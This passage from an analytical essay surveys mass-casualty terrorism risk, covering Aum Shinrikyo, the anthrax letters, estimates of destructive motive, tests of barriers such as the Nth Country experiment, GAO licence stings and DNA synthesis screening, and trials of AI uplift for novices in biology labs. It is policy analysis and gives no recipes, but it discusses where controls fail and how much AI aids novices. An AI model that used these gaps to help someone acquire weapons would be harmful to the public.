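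It is hard to tell how much of Aum Shinrikyo's failure was due to the difficulty of the task and how much to the cult's own incompetence. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, emphasises that the cult had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and still could not make a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. That suggests the task was very difficult. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often claim, but he thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much. A better-run group might therefore have got further. He also points out that the cult would probably have failed even if it had obtained deadly bacteria, because it would then have had to grow them, avoid infecting its own members and spread them effectively. A competent successor would have to do all of this too, so the case is still somewhat reassuring.

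Danzig and colleagues are worried by Aum Shinrikyo's persistence. The cult kept going after accidents and failures, trying another weapon when one didn't work and replacing a truck that burned with a better one. They compare the danger to Russian roulette, since a long run of harmless failures does not mean that the next attempt will fail. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the cult's doctor, believed that it would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years, though nobody can check this.

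### Why the police acted late

The Japanese police had reason to suspect Aum as early as November 1989, because one of Sakamoto's killers had left a cult badge in his flat. Officers visited the cult 16 days after the murders, when Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. In 1993 the police took samples of the slurry in Tokyo after neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody tested the samples until after the underground attack. In Matsumoto the police concentrated on one of the victims, who had weedkiller at home.

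Part of the explanation is that Japanese law gave religious organisations wide freedom and did not ban making poison gas. Late in 1994 the police found chemical traces of sarin in the soil outside the cult's factory, but they still needed to connect Aum to a particular crime. A fingerprint eventually tied a member to a kidnapping, and the police planned raids for 22 March 1995. The cult found out and attacked the underground two days earlier.

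Even this weak policing hindered the cult's weapons work. In October 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult wrongly expected a raid on its weapons sites and dismantled them, and its biological programme did not resume until 1992. In January 1995 a newspaper reported the traces of sarin, and the cult destroyed its stock, including about 20 litres of the nerve agent. The sarin it hurriedly made for the underground attack was only about half as pure as the batch used in Matsumoto.

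Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can badly disrupt a weapons programme even if it deters nobody. But the planned police raids on Aum Shinrikyo also prompted the cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The police could accept that terrible trade-off because the weapon was weak. If the cult had had a pathogen that could kill a billion people after one release, two days' notice of a raid might have given it enough time to destroy civilisation.

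### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison later found on a computer in Kabul, bin Laden's ally Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara, after his own failures, decided instead that the Americans had exaggerated the danger to trick terrorists into wasting their time.

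Al-Qaeda's biological programme began with a budget of a few thousand dollars. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist to look for supplies in Europe, and then Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biology, to work on anthrax near Kandahar. Sufaat had been there for only a few months when the US-led invasion of Afghanistan ended the work in late 2001. There is no public evidence that he ever had a deadly strain. But a US commission on intelligence failures reported in 2005 that the programme was further advanced than American agencies had thought before the war. Danzig and colleagues expect such mistakes. Even with years of hindsight and help from insiders, they had to correct their account of Aum's sarin production for the second edition.

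In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI first pursued the wrong scientist, who later received a settlement worth millions of dollars. It then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory for decades. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

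If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, the attacker had the skill and the access to bacteria that Aum lacked. He does not seem to have wanted mass death. Some of the letters told readers to take penicillin, and prosecutors suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for his vaccine research. No publicly known person has combined that level of skill with Aum's desire to kill on a mass scale.

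### Obstacles that recur

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that experts have paid too much attention to materials and published information. In her account of Aum and the Soviet and Iraqi state programmes, success depends on whether people can build up tacit knowledge, share it and keep a team together long enough to use it. Much of this knowledge is spread across a group, so a stolen set of instructions or a recruit with a good degree may help less than outsiders fear.

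Secrecy makes it harder to develop these weapons, because people who are hiding cannot advertise for staff, ask colleagues for advice or admit a failure to an outside expert. They also have to hide for longer when the weapon is harder to make. Danzig and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that conventional bombs take days, chemical weapons weeks, biological weapons months and nuclear weapons years. Rivalry also hinders the work when leaders judge it by the rank or loyalty of the person who did it.

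A trusted insider avoids most of these problems because his employer has already trained him and given him a reason to be in the laboratory. The obstacles also depend on the technology of the time. If a machine, a commercial service or an AI model could do the steps that now need hands-on skill, a small group would have less need for a team and would have to trust fewer people.

### What a few famous cases can show

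Researchers know so much about Aum because it killed people in the capital of a rich country and its members then stood trial. Reader, in *Globally Aum*, calls it one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions, but the attack made it infamous around the world. Researchers are much less likely to have written about groups that gave up early or poisoned only themselves. Aum's botulinum attacks went unnoticed at the time, and they might still be unknown if the cult had dissolved in 1991.

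In 1972 Chicago police arrested two students who had planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with their friends. They had grown some bacteria, but two recruits informed on them. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep people from voting in a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Someone who studied these less famous cases first might think biological attacks are easier to carry out, but less deadly, than someone who started with Aum would.

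Famous cases can also mislead forecasters. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. A quarter of a century later, nothing on the scale they feared had happened.

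The cases show that some people have wanted to kill enormous numbers of strangers and have worked at it for years. They also show obstacles that stopped people. They cannot provide a failure rate for the future, because there are too few cases and the people in them used the tools of the 1970s to the early 2000s. One group's failure to grow bacteria in 1993, for example, is very weak evidence about whether a group that might not need to grow them would fail.

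### Counting attacks

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. In a 2022 paper, Derrick Tin and two colleagues counted 33 biological attacks in the database between 1970 and 2019, which killed 9 people and injured 806. The poisoning of salad bars in Oregon caused most of the injuries.

Databases of attacks record what people did, which is a poor guide to what they wanted. Most terrorists have limited political aims and would lose support if they killed millions, but others might have done so if they had been able to. The databases also miss many attempts that failed unnoticed.

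In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Among the larger attacks, each tenfold rise in the death toll made an attack about 25 times rarer. They estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance that at least one attack as large as those of 11 September 2001 would occur during those 40 years, so the 2001 attacks were not an extreme outlier.

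By the same rule, an attack that killed 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would be about 70 million times rarer than one that killed 3,000. But in the studies of chemical and biological terrorism that modellers have used, the chance of an attack falls only with the square root of the death toll, so the larger attack would be about 630 times rarer. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Bombs and guns dominate the larger data set behind the first estimate, and no bomb terrorists have had could kill a billion people. Its steeper curve may therefore reflect the limits of explosives more than the motives of attackers.

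### Pilots who crashed on purpose

Airline pilots provide a better test of motive, because they all have the means to kill many people. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have blamed a pilot's deliberate act for at least five other passenger airliner crashes since 1982, though some of these findings are disputed. Pilots may also have deliberately caused the disappearance of a Malaysia Airlines flight in 2014 and the crash of a China Eastern flight in 2022.

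If the world had an average of 200,000 airline pilots over those four decades, which is a rough guess, that makes 8 million pilot-years. Six to eight deliberate crashes would then be just under one per million pilots per year, or about one pilot in 40,000 over a 30-year career. That career rate is well above one in a million, even though airlines select their pilots and doctors examine them regularly.

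This makes it easier to believe that a small share of any large population would do something terrible even if it killed them. But the pilots probably wanted to die, except for one who was severely mentally ill, and the passengers happened to be there. A pilot can also act on an impulse that lasts a few minutes, whereas somebody building a weapon would have to keep the same intention for months or years and direct it at strangers everywhere.

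### Asking people whether they want destruction

Surveys suggest that destructive wishes are far more common than this. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a questionnaire to measure what they call the "need for chaos". One item asks people how far they agree that they fantasise about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Thomas Edsall reported in the *New York Times* in 2019 that 24 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement "I think society should be burned to the ground". Forty per cent agreed that, when they thought about political and social institutions, they could not help thinking "just let them all burn".

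Most of the 24 per cent of American adults who agreed with this were probably expressing anger. If they all meant it literally, there would be more than 60 million such people, and some would presumably have acted on it. The researchers designed the scale to explain why people share hostile political rumours. They think the attitude appeals to people who feel they have less status than they deserve and hope to gain some when the existing order falls. Such people expect to survive the collapse, so they probably do not belong to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. A later study by the same researchers and three colleagues found that some high scorers want to rebuild society, while others seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake.

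Careless and joking answers are another problem when surveys measure rare attitudes. In an online opt-in survey by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. A survey with that much noise can't detect a group that makes up one person in a million. Even if everyone answered honestly, a sample of 10,000 people would most likely include no one from that group.

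Honest answers can also describe thoughts that people never act on. Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked American students in 1993 whether they had ever fantasised about killing somebody, and 73 per cent of the men and 66 per cent of the women said yes. That year, about one American in 10,000 was murdered. A person who fantasises about killing must still decide to do it and usually plan it, and everything that normally holds people back must fail. Mass murder with a weapon that takes months to build requires much more resolve and planning, and a much more complete failure of those restraints.

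### Testing one in a million

No survey or database can confirm Bostrom's estimate that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would be undeterred by any punishment. The surveys produce absurdly high numbers, while far fewer than 8,000 people are known to have plotted to wipe out most of humanity. That small count does not refute Bostrom, since most people who wanted to do this would have had no realistic way of doing it and so no reason to begin. The cases of pilots who deliberately crashed passenger planes suggest that his estimate is not wildly pessimistic for people who would kill a planeload of strangers, but it remains a guess for people who would kill a billion.

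The number is much smaller among people with the relevant skills. If one in a million of the roughly 180,000 genetics researchers in Sotos's count belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the expected number would be 0.18, with a 16 per cent chance of at least one. That chance is still worrying if one such person could end civilisation, but there would most likely be none.

The calculation assumes that motive and skill are unrelated. If scientists were ten times less likely than other people to want a catastrophe, the chance of finding at least one scientist who did would fall to about 2 per cent. Long training might have this effect by filtering out unstable people and giving the rest a career to lose.

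If scientists were ten times more likely to want one, the chance would rise to 83 per cent. A job can create the motive, as prosecutors believed had happened to Ivins. Extremist groups also do not recruit at random. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that nearly half of the Islamist radicals whose university subject they could identify had studied engineering, far more than the share of engineers in the radicals' home countries. Gambetta and Hertog consider several explanations, including blocked careers and a liking for order, which may not apply to biologists.

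Aum's history suggests a further problem with treating destructive people as a fixed share of the population, because a count of those who already want a catastrophe leaves out people whom a leader could persuade or break psychologically. Nakagawa was a young doctor who joined because he wanted to understand strange states of consciousness, and no questionnaire in 1987 would have identified him as a future mass murderer. Within months of becoming a monk, he helped to murder the Sakamoto family. The killings left him depressed, so Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month while recorded sermons played day and night. He came out trusting Asahara again and took part in later attacks.

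### Who might want humanity gone

In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres considers several kinds of people who might do so if they could. Apocalyptic believers may think that mass death will fulfil a prophecy and lead to a better world, as Asahara did. Some radical environmentalists think that the planet would be better off without humans, and in the 1990s a small internet group called the Gaia Liberation Front openly recommended human extinction. A moral theory could also lead someone to want this. For example, a strict negative utilitarian, who believes that nothing matters except reducing suffering, might conclude that ending all life would be a kindness. Other people have private grievances against everybody. One of the two students who carried out the 1999 Columbine school massacre wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind.

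Torres's list is useful because people in different categories may respond to different things. A prophecy can fail or change, and someone who believes it may listen to a religious authority. Arguments might persuade a philosopher. Someone with a grievance may need psychiatric help, or friends. But the list doesn't show how many people are in each category, and a vivid example may not be typical. Almost everyone who holds one of these philosophical or environmental views would be horrified by the idea of killing anybody.

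Ćirković also argues that membership of the apocalyptic residual changes over time, like that of the richest 1 per cent, which changes every year. He thinks what makes people join matters more than who belongs to it at any given time. He blames totalitarianism, which leads people to join in two ways. Some embrace the regime's contempt for life, which he illustrates with the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!". Others suffer under such a regime and come to despise humanity. He is more hopeful about the second group, because their opposition to tyranny suggests a moral sense that could help rehabilitate them.

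Ćirković bases his claim linking such people to totalitarianism on the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, but the novel includes a counterexample. The astrophysicist's chief collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity out of concern for other species. The real cases are mixed. Al-Zawahiri spent three years in prison in authoritarian Egypt, where he said that guards tortured him. Asahara, Ivins and the Chicago students grew up in democracies, though Asahara's cult, Aum, became a small tyranny that forcibly confined people and murdered dissenters. Ćirković uses "totalitarian" broadly enough to cover ideologies as well as governments, so he could count Aum as support. But if any murderous group with a strict ideology counts as totalitarian, the claim is partly true by definition. To test it properly, researchers would need to compare how often such people come from free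 and unfree societies, and nobody has enough cases for that.

A common reply to such lists is that hardly anyone wants a global catastrophe. Most groups that kill on a large scale want something else, such as territory or revenge, and they want their own people to survive. Governments can sometimes bargain with them or offer them other ways to get part of what they want. People who want the catastrophe for its own sake are much rarer, and they should have more trouble finding money and competent allies. This is a good reason to expect fewer attempts than Bostrom's 8,000 potential attackers might suggest. The argument is weaker for a technology that one person could use alone, because that person would not need allies.

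### Lone attackers, groups and states

Some critics think that the search for a lone madman distracts from more important culprits. Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in the BBC Future article *Agents of Doom* (2021) that a small number of powerful states and companies produce most of the danger, through nuclear arsenals, fossil fuels and the race to build new technologies. They take these risks for profit, or because they fear what will happen if a rival gets ahead, and none of them wants to end civilisation. If he is right, a government that watches its citizens for signs of apocalyptic beliefs may be overlooking the main sources of danger, and may itself be a larger threat than the people it watches.

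The case histories partly support him. The deadliest group in them needed a hierarchy, a large income and dozens of workers. According to the FBI, one man carried out the anthrax letter attacks alone, but his training and the bacteria came from a government laboratory. Danzig and colleagues are especially concerned about links between governments and terrorists, because a state usually has more workers and more opportunities to bring in outside experts, although it also has to keep its work secret.

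Defenders of the focus on individuals can answer that states and large groups dominate the record because only they have had the means. They fear that technology will change this, and the historical record cannot rule that out. Bostrom's scheme also covers states, under Type-2a, so accepting it does not mean focusing only on individuals. But governments have limited budgets and police powers, and must decide where to use them. For now, there is much better evidence that states can cause a catastrophe than that individuals can. The case for watching individuals depends on how quickly the barriers that stopped Aum are weakening.

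## Tests of the barriers to dangerous materials and know-how

Aum Shinrikyo's failures cannot show whether the same obstacles would stop someone today. Researchers and government investigators have tested some of those obstacles directly by having people attempt part of what an attacker would need to do. Some tests cover the knowledge needed to design a weapon, while others cover access to materials or the practical skill of working with them.

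### Designing a bomb from public sources

In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further states would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs such weapons, set up an experiment to see whether physicists without access to secrets could design one. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, has collected the surviving records, but the Department of Energy has blacked out most of their technical content.

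The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their PhDs. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could use only published literature and unclassified computing and technical help. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have revealed something. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers.

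The young physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler type that destroyed Hiroshima, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. By April 1967 the design was ready for a "hypothetical test". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. The wartime scientists at Los Alamos had been far more experienced, but the young physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research.

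The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the result deserves its fame. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) points out that nobody outside the government can check whether the bomb would have worked. Parts of the laboratory's own critique are unredacted. Its calculations, which used computer codes the three physicists did not have, did not match some of their predictions, and its reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. Documents released since then slightly strengthen the case that the design would have worked, because Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". But both statements describe evidence that is still secret.

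When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done what these three did, Frank suggested not, because they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also doubted that a country could gain the understanding it needed even from stolen blueprints. The three produced only a paper design, so they never had to shape the explosives or machine the metal.

The experiment did not test how hard it is to get plutonium, because the physicists could assume that their imaginary country would make it. The final report did estimate the cost, however. Producing 50 kilograms would take a 200-megawatt reactor and several processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build, or nearly $600 million in today's money. Running them would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year. By comparison, two or three physicists had produced the design in three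 years. Even if Wellerstein is right that the design needed more work, a government that could afford the reactor could also afford more physicists.

The lesson is less clear for a small group. Decades later, Selden thought terrorists could develop a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources, which describes very few groups. But terrorists would not need a militarily significant yield, and Wellerstein notes that an explosion of less than a kiloton could kill enough people for their purposes.

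### Buying radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources that somebody could put in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks sources from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 3 source is dangerous if people handle or guard it badly, while sources in categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

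In the United States, buyers of radioactive sources need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that regulates sources under an agreement with the NRC. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested this system with fictitious companies. In 2007 the NRC gave one of them a licence, and two suppliers then agreed to ship machines that together contained a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. The investigators also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew the application when its examiners said they would visit the company's office.

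In a second test, which GAO reported in 2016, investigators rented empty premises for three fictitious companies and applied for three licences. The controls worked in two cases. In the third, the company got its licence, and sellers agreed to supply amounts that together would have reached a category 2 quantity.

The most recent test began in 2020 and focused more on sellers than on licence applications. According to the NRC, investigators set up five shell companies in four states, and two American vendors accepted their orders for category 3 sources. World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud* explains that sales in categories 1 and 2 required an independent check of the buyer's licence, but those in category 3 did not. The regulator told GAO that it planned new verification rules by late 2023 but would not make an immediate correction.

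A covert test proves that somebody can get past a control if it succeeds even once, but a refusal shows only that one attempt failed. The 2016 result suggests that each application has a one in three chance of getting through, though three cases are too few to rely on. At that rate, somebody who applied three times would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one licence. A real attacker would be taking a bigger risk than GAO's staff, who had no reason to fear prison, because a refusal might lead to a police inquiry.

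No dirty bomb could come near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the tests are more useful as evidence of how well a rich country's ordinary licensing works when someone tries to deceive it. It works fairly often, which may be good enough for dirty bombs. The failures also look easy to fix. In 2007, an office visit was enough to make the investigators give up on a state licence, and the more dangerous categories of material already had the independent check.

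### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely buy custom-made DNA from companies. After scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised genetic material in 2002, some of these companies began checking orders for signs of misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American policy from that point.

A company screens an order mainly by comparing the sequence with known "sequences of concern", such as those from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for it. US government guidance also recommends that everyone involved keep records when such sequences are transferred, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The same guidance covers manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory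 make its own DNA. Not every company screens its orders, and screening doesn't catch every dangerous one, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and other published work.

The American rules on screening were voluntary for years. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

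The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers that check both customers and sequences. The requirement takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that the agency in charge would get enough money to do the work.

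The U.S. DNA screening policy is still a condition attached to grants, so a company with no federally funded customers can ignore it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that only Congress can extend the duty to everyone else. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen, and set up audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

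Other countries have not gone further. Earlier in 2026 the newsletter The Counterfactual found no country with a law that required all DNA suppliers to screen orders or customers. California had a rule, but it covered only the state university system. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American effort with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. This route is promising where global governance is weak, but it gives no leverage over companies that sell only outside the United States.

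In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Reaching those goals would put a serious obstacle in front of most would-be attackers, but it would not be enough for "moderately easy bio-doom", where practically every attempt has to fail. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

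### Novices in a laboratory

Many experts have expected tacit knowledge to be a more lasting barrier than secrecy or screening. AI might weaken that barrier by coaching people through the work. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what was available before.

An early study by the research institute RAND (2024) tested only planning. Teams drew up plans for a biological attack with or without a language model, and experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models then improved quickly, and OpenAI's o3 outperformed expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. But METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

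AI clearly helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor closer to three and a half. In one long-form virology test, though, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

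Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, and its results surprised the forecasters. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

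The participants worked alone on tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The core sequence of tasks was to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each had come from.

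Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with five people with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn more about handling cells by watching than by reading.

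### Why the trial leaves the question open

With so few successes, chance could easily have decided which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the actual rates were far too low for a sample of that size. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

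After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success, but they make a tenfold effect on a typical task very unlikely for those models and users.

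The same analysis put the gain for the whole core sequence at only 1.3, with an equally wide interval. The data therefore do not support multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step of the chain, which would give an almost threefold gain over three steps.

Righetti's model of epidemic risk, which predates the results, treated an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates succeeding as a mark of serious danger. In the trial, the simple comparison between the groups has an upper limit of 2.62 times, which would raise a 6.6 per cent success rate to about 17 per cent. An increase of roughly the size Righetti used is therefore just within what the trial allows, although it is far from the most likely reading. The trial and the model are only loosely comparable, because making a harmless virus in simplified steps is a different task from the one he modelled.

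The participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be in some ways, because the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and participants did not have to find materials, hide what they were doing or join the steps into one project. It was also harder in that they could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for advice, and they had eight weeks, whereas Aum's members kept trying for years.

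The most obvious limit is that all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks to see what went wrong in the DNA task. In the original count, only 12 of the 56 people who requested the right materials succeeded (21 per cent), which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part could have been 41 per cent.

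Wrong advice from the models was a common cause, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This weakens the trial as evidence that hands-on skill is a lasting barrier. However, the 41 per cent figure is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Correct answers in a later check also don't show that a model would help a beginner in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best experiment on the subject tested AI systems that are now more than a year out of date.

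### Which barriers last

The knowledge barrier is the first to erode, and a state can do little to restore it because published papers can't be recalled. In the 1960s, physicists at Livermore got most of what they needed to design a nuclear weapon from a library. Keeping the remaining details secret can still delay people, which is why the Department of Energy continues to censor the 1967 report on the physicists' work.

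Experts disagree about how much of a barrier skill is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience with their colleagues, warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills. The Boston trial supports them on one point, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive. The organisers had expected this to be difficult, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But hardly anyone, with or without AI, got through the whole sequence. Software is also taking over some specialist computer work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can make a start on using specialised biological design tools. A state cannot lock up skill as it can plutonium. It can vet people who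 work in sensitive laboratories, and AI companies can restrict what their models will help with, but neither measure affects what somebody has already learned.

Materials are the barrier that a state can guard best, if they are scarce and hard to make. Plutonium is both, and a reactor with several hundred staff is hard to hide. Radioactive sources have thousands of legitimate users, so controls depend on paperwork and on officials who check it. Synthetic DNA is harder to guard than either, because many companies sell it cheaply and benchtop machines let laboratories make their own. New technology can also weaken this barrier, as laser enrichment might for uranium. But a regulator can close a gap in its controls once it learns of it, while nobody can make a public design secret again.

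Weakening one barrier also means that another has to be stricter to let through the same number of people. Suppose that 1,000 people want to build a biological weapon, 5 per cent of them have the skill, and 10 per cent of those could get the materials, which leaves five people. If AI raised the share with the skill to 20 per cent, controls on materials would have to cut the share who could get them from 10 to 2.5 per cent to keep the number at five.

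## The record of international agreements

A government that guards its own plutonium still depends on other governments to guard theirs. Since 1945 states have made agreements to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and two kinds of pollution, but no higher authority exists to enforce them. A few have worked very well, while others have achieved little. The Soviet Union, a founding member of the ban on biological weapons, secretly broke it on an enormous scale.

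### Stopping the spread of the bomb

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed something close to a world authority over atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have owned or managed every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Its inspectors could have gone anywhere, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running.

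Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which the bombs would be destroyed before controls began. Either order left one side exposed. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet plan would have ended that monopoly before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Neither government would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

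The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons but committed them to negotiate disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build such weapons and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The inspectors measure, seal and film nuclear material, and compare what they find with each country's records.

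In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other anti-proliferation efforts for the low number.

It is difficult to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Bombs are also expensive, many countries that could build one have American protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty because they wanted the bomb.

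International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have a mixed record of detecting nuclear violations, and any enforcement comes from individual states strong enough and willing to use force. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret enrichment programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections, but countries can refuse them. In 1992 inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but nobody could make the country comply. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

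### The Khan network

The largest known leak of nuclear weapons technology began in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, copied designs for uranium centrifuges and took them home to Pakistan's bomb programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and a bomb design to Libya. The network evaded export controls by ordering parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia and Turkey.

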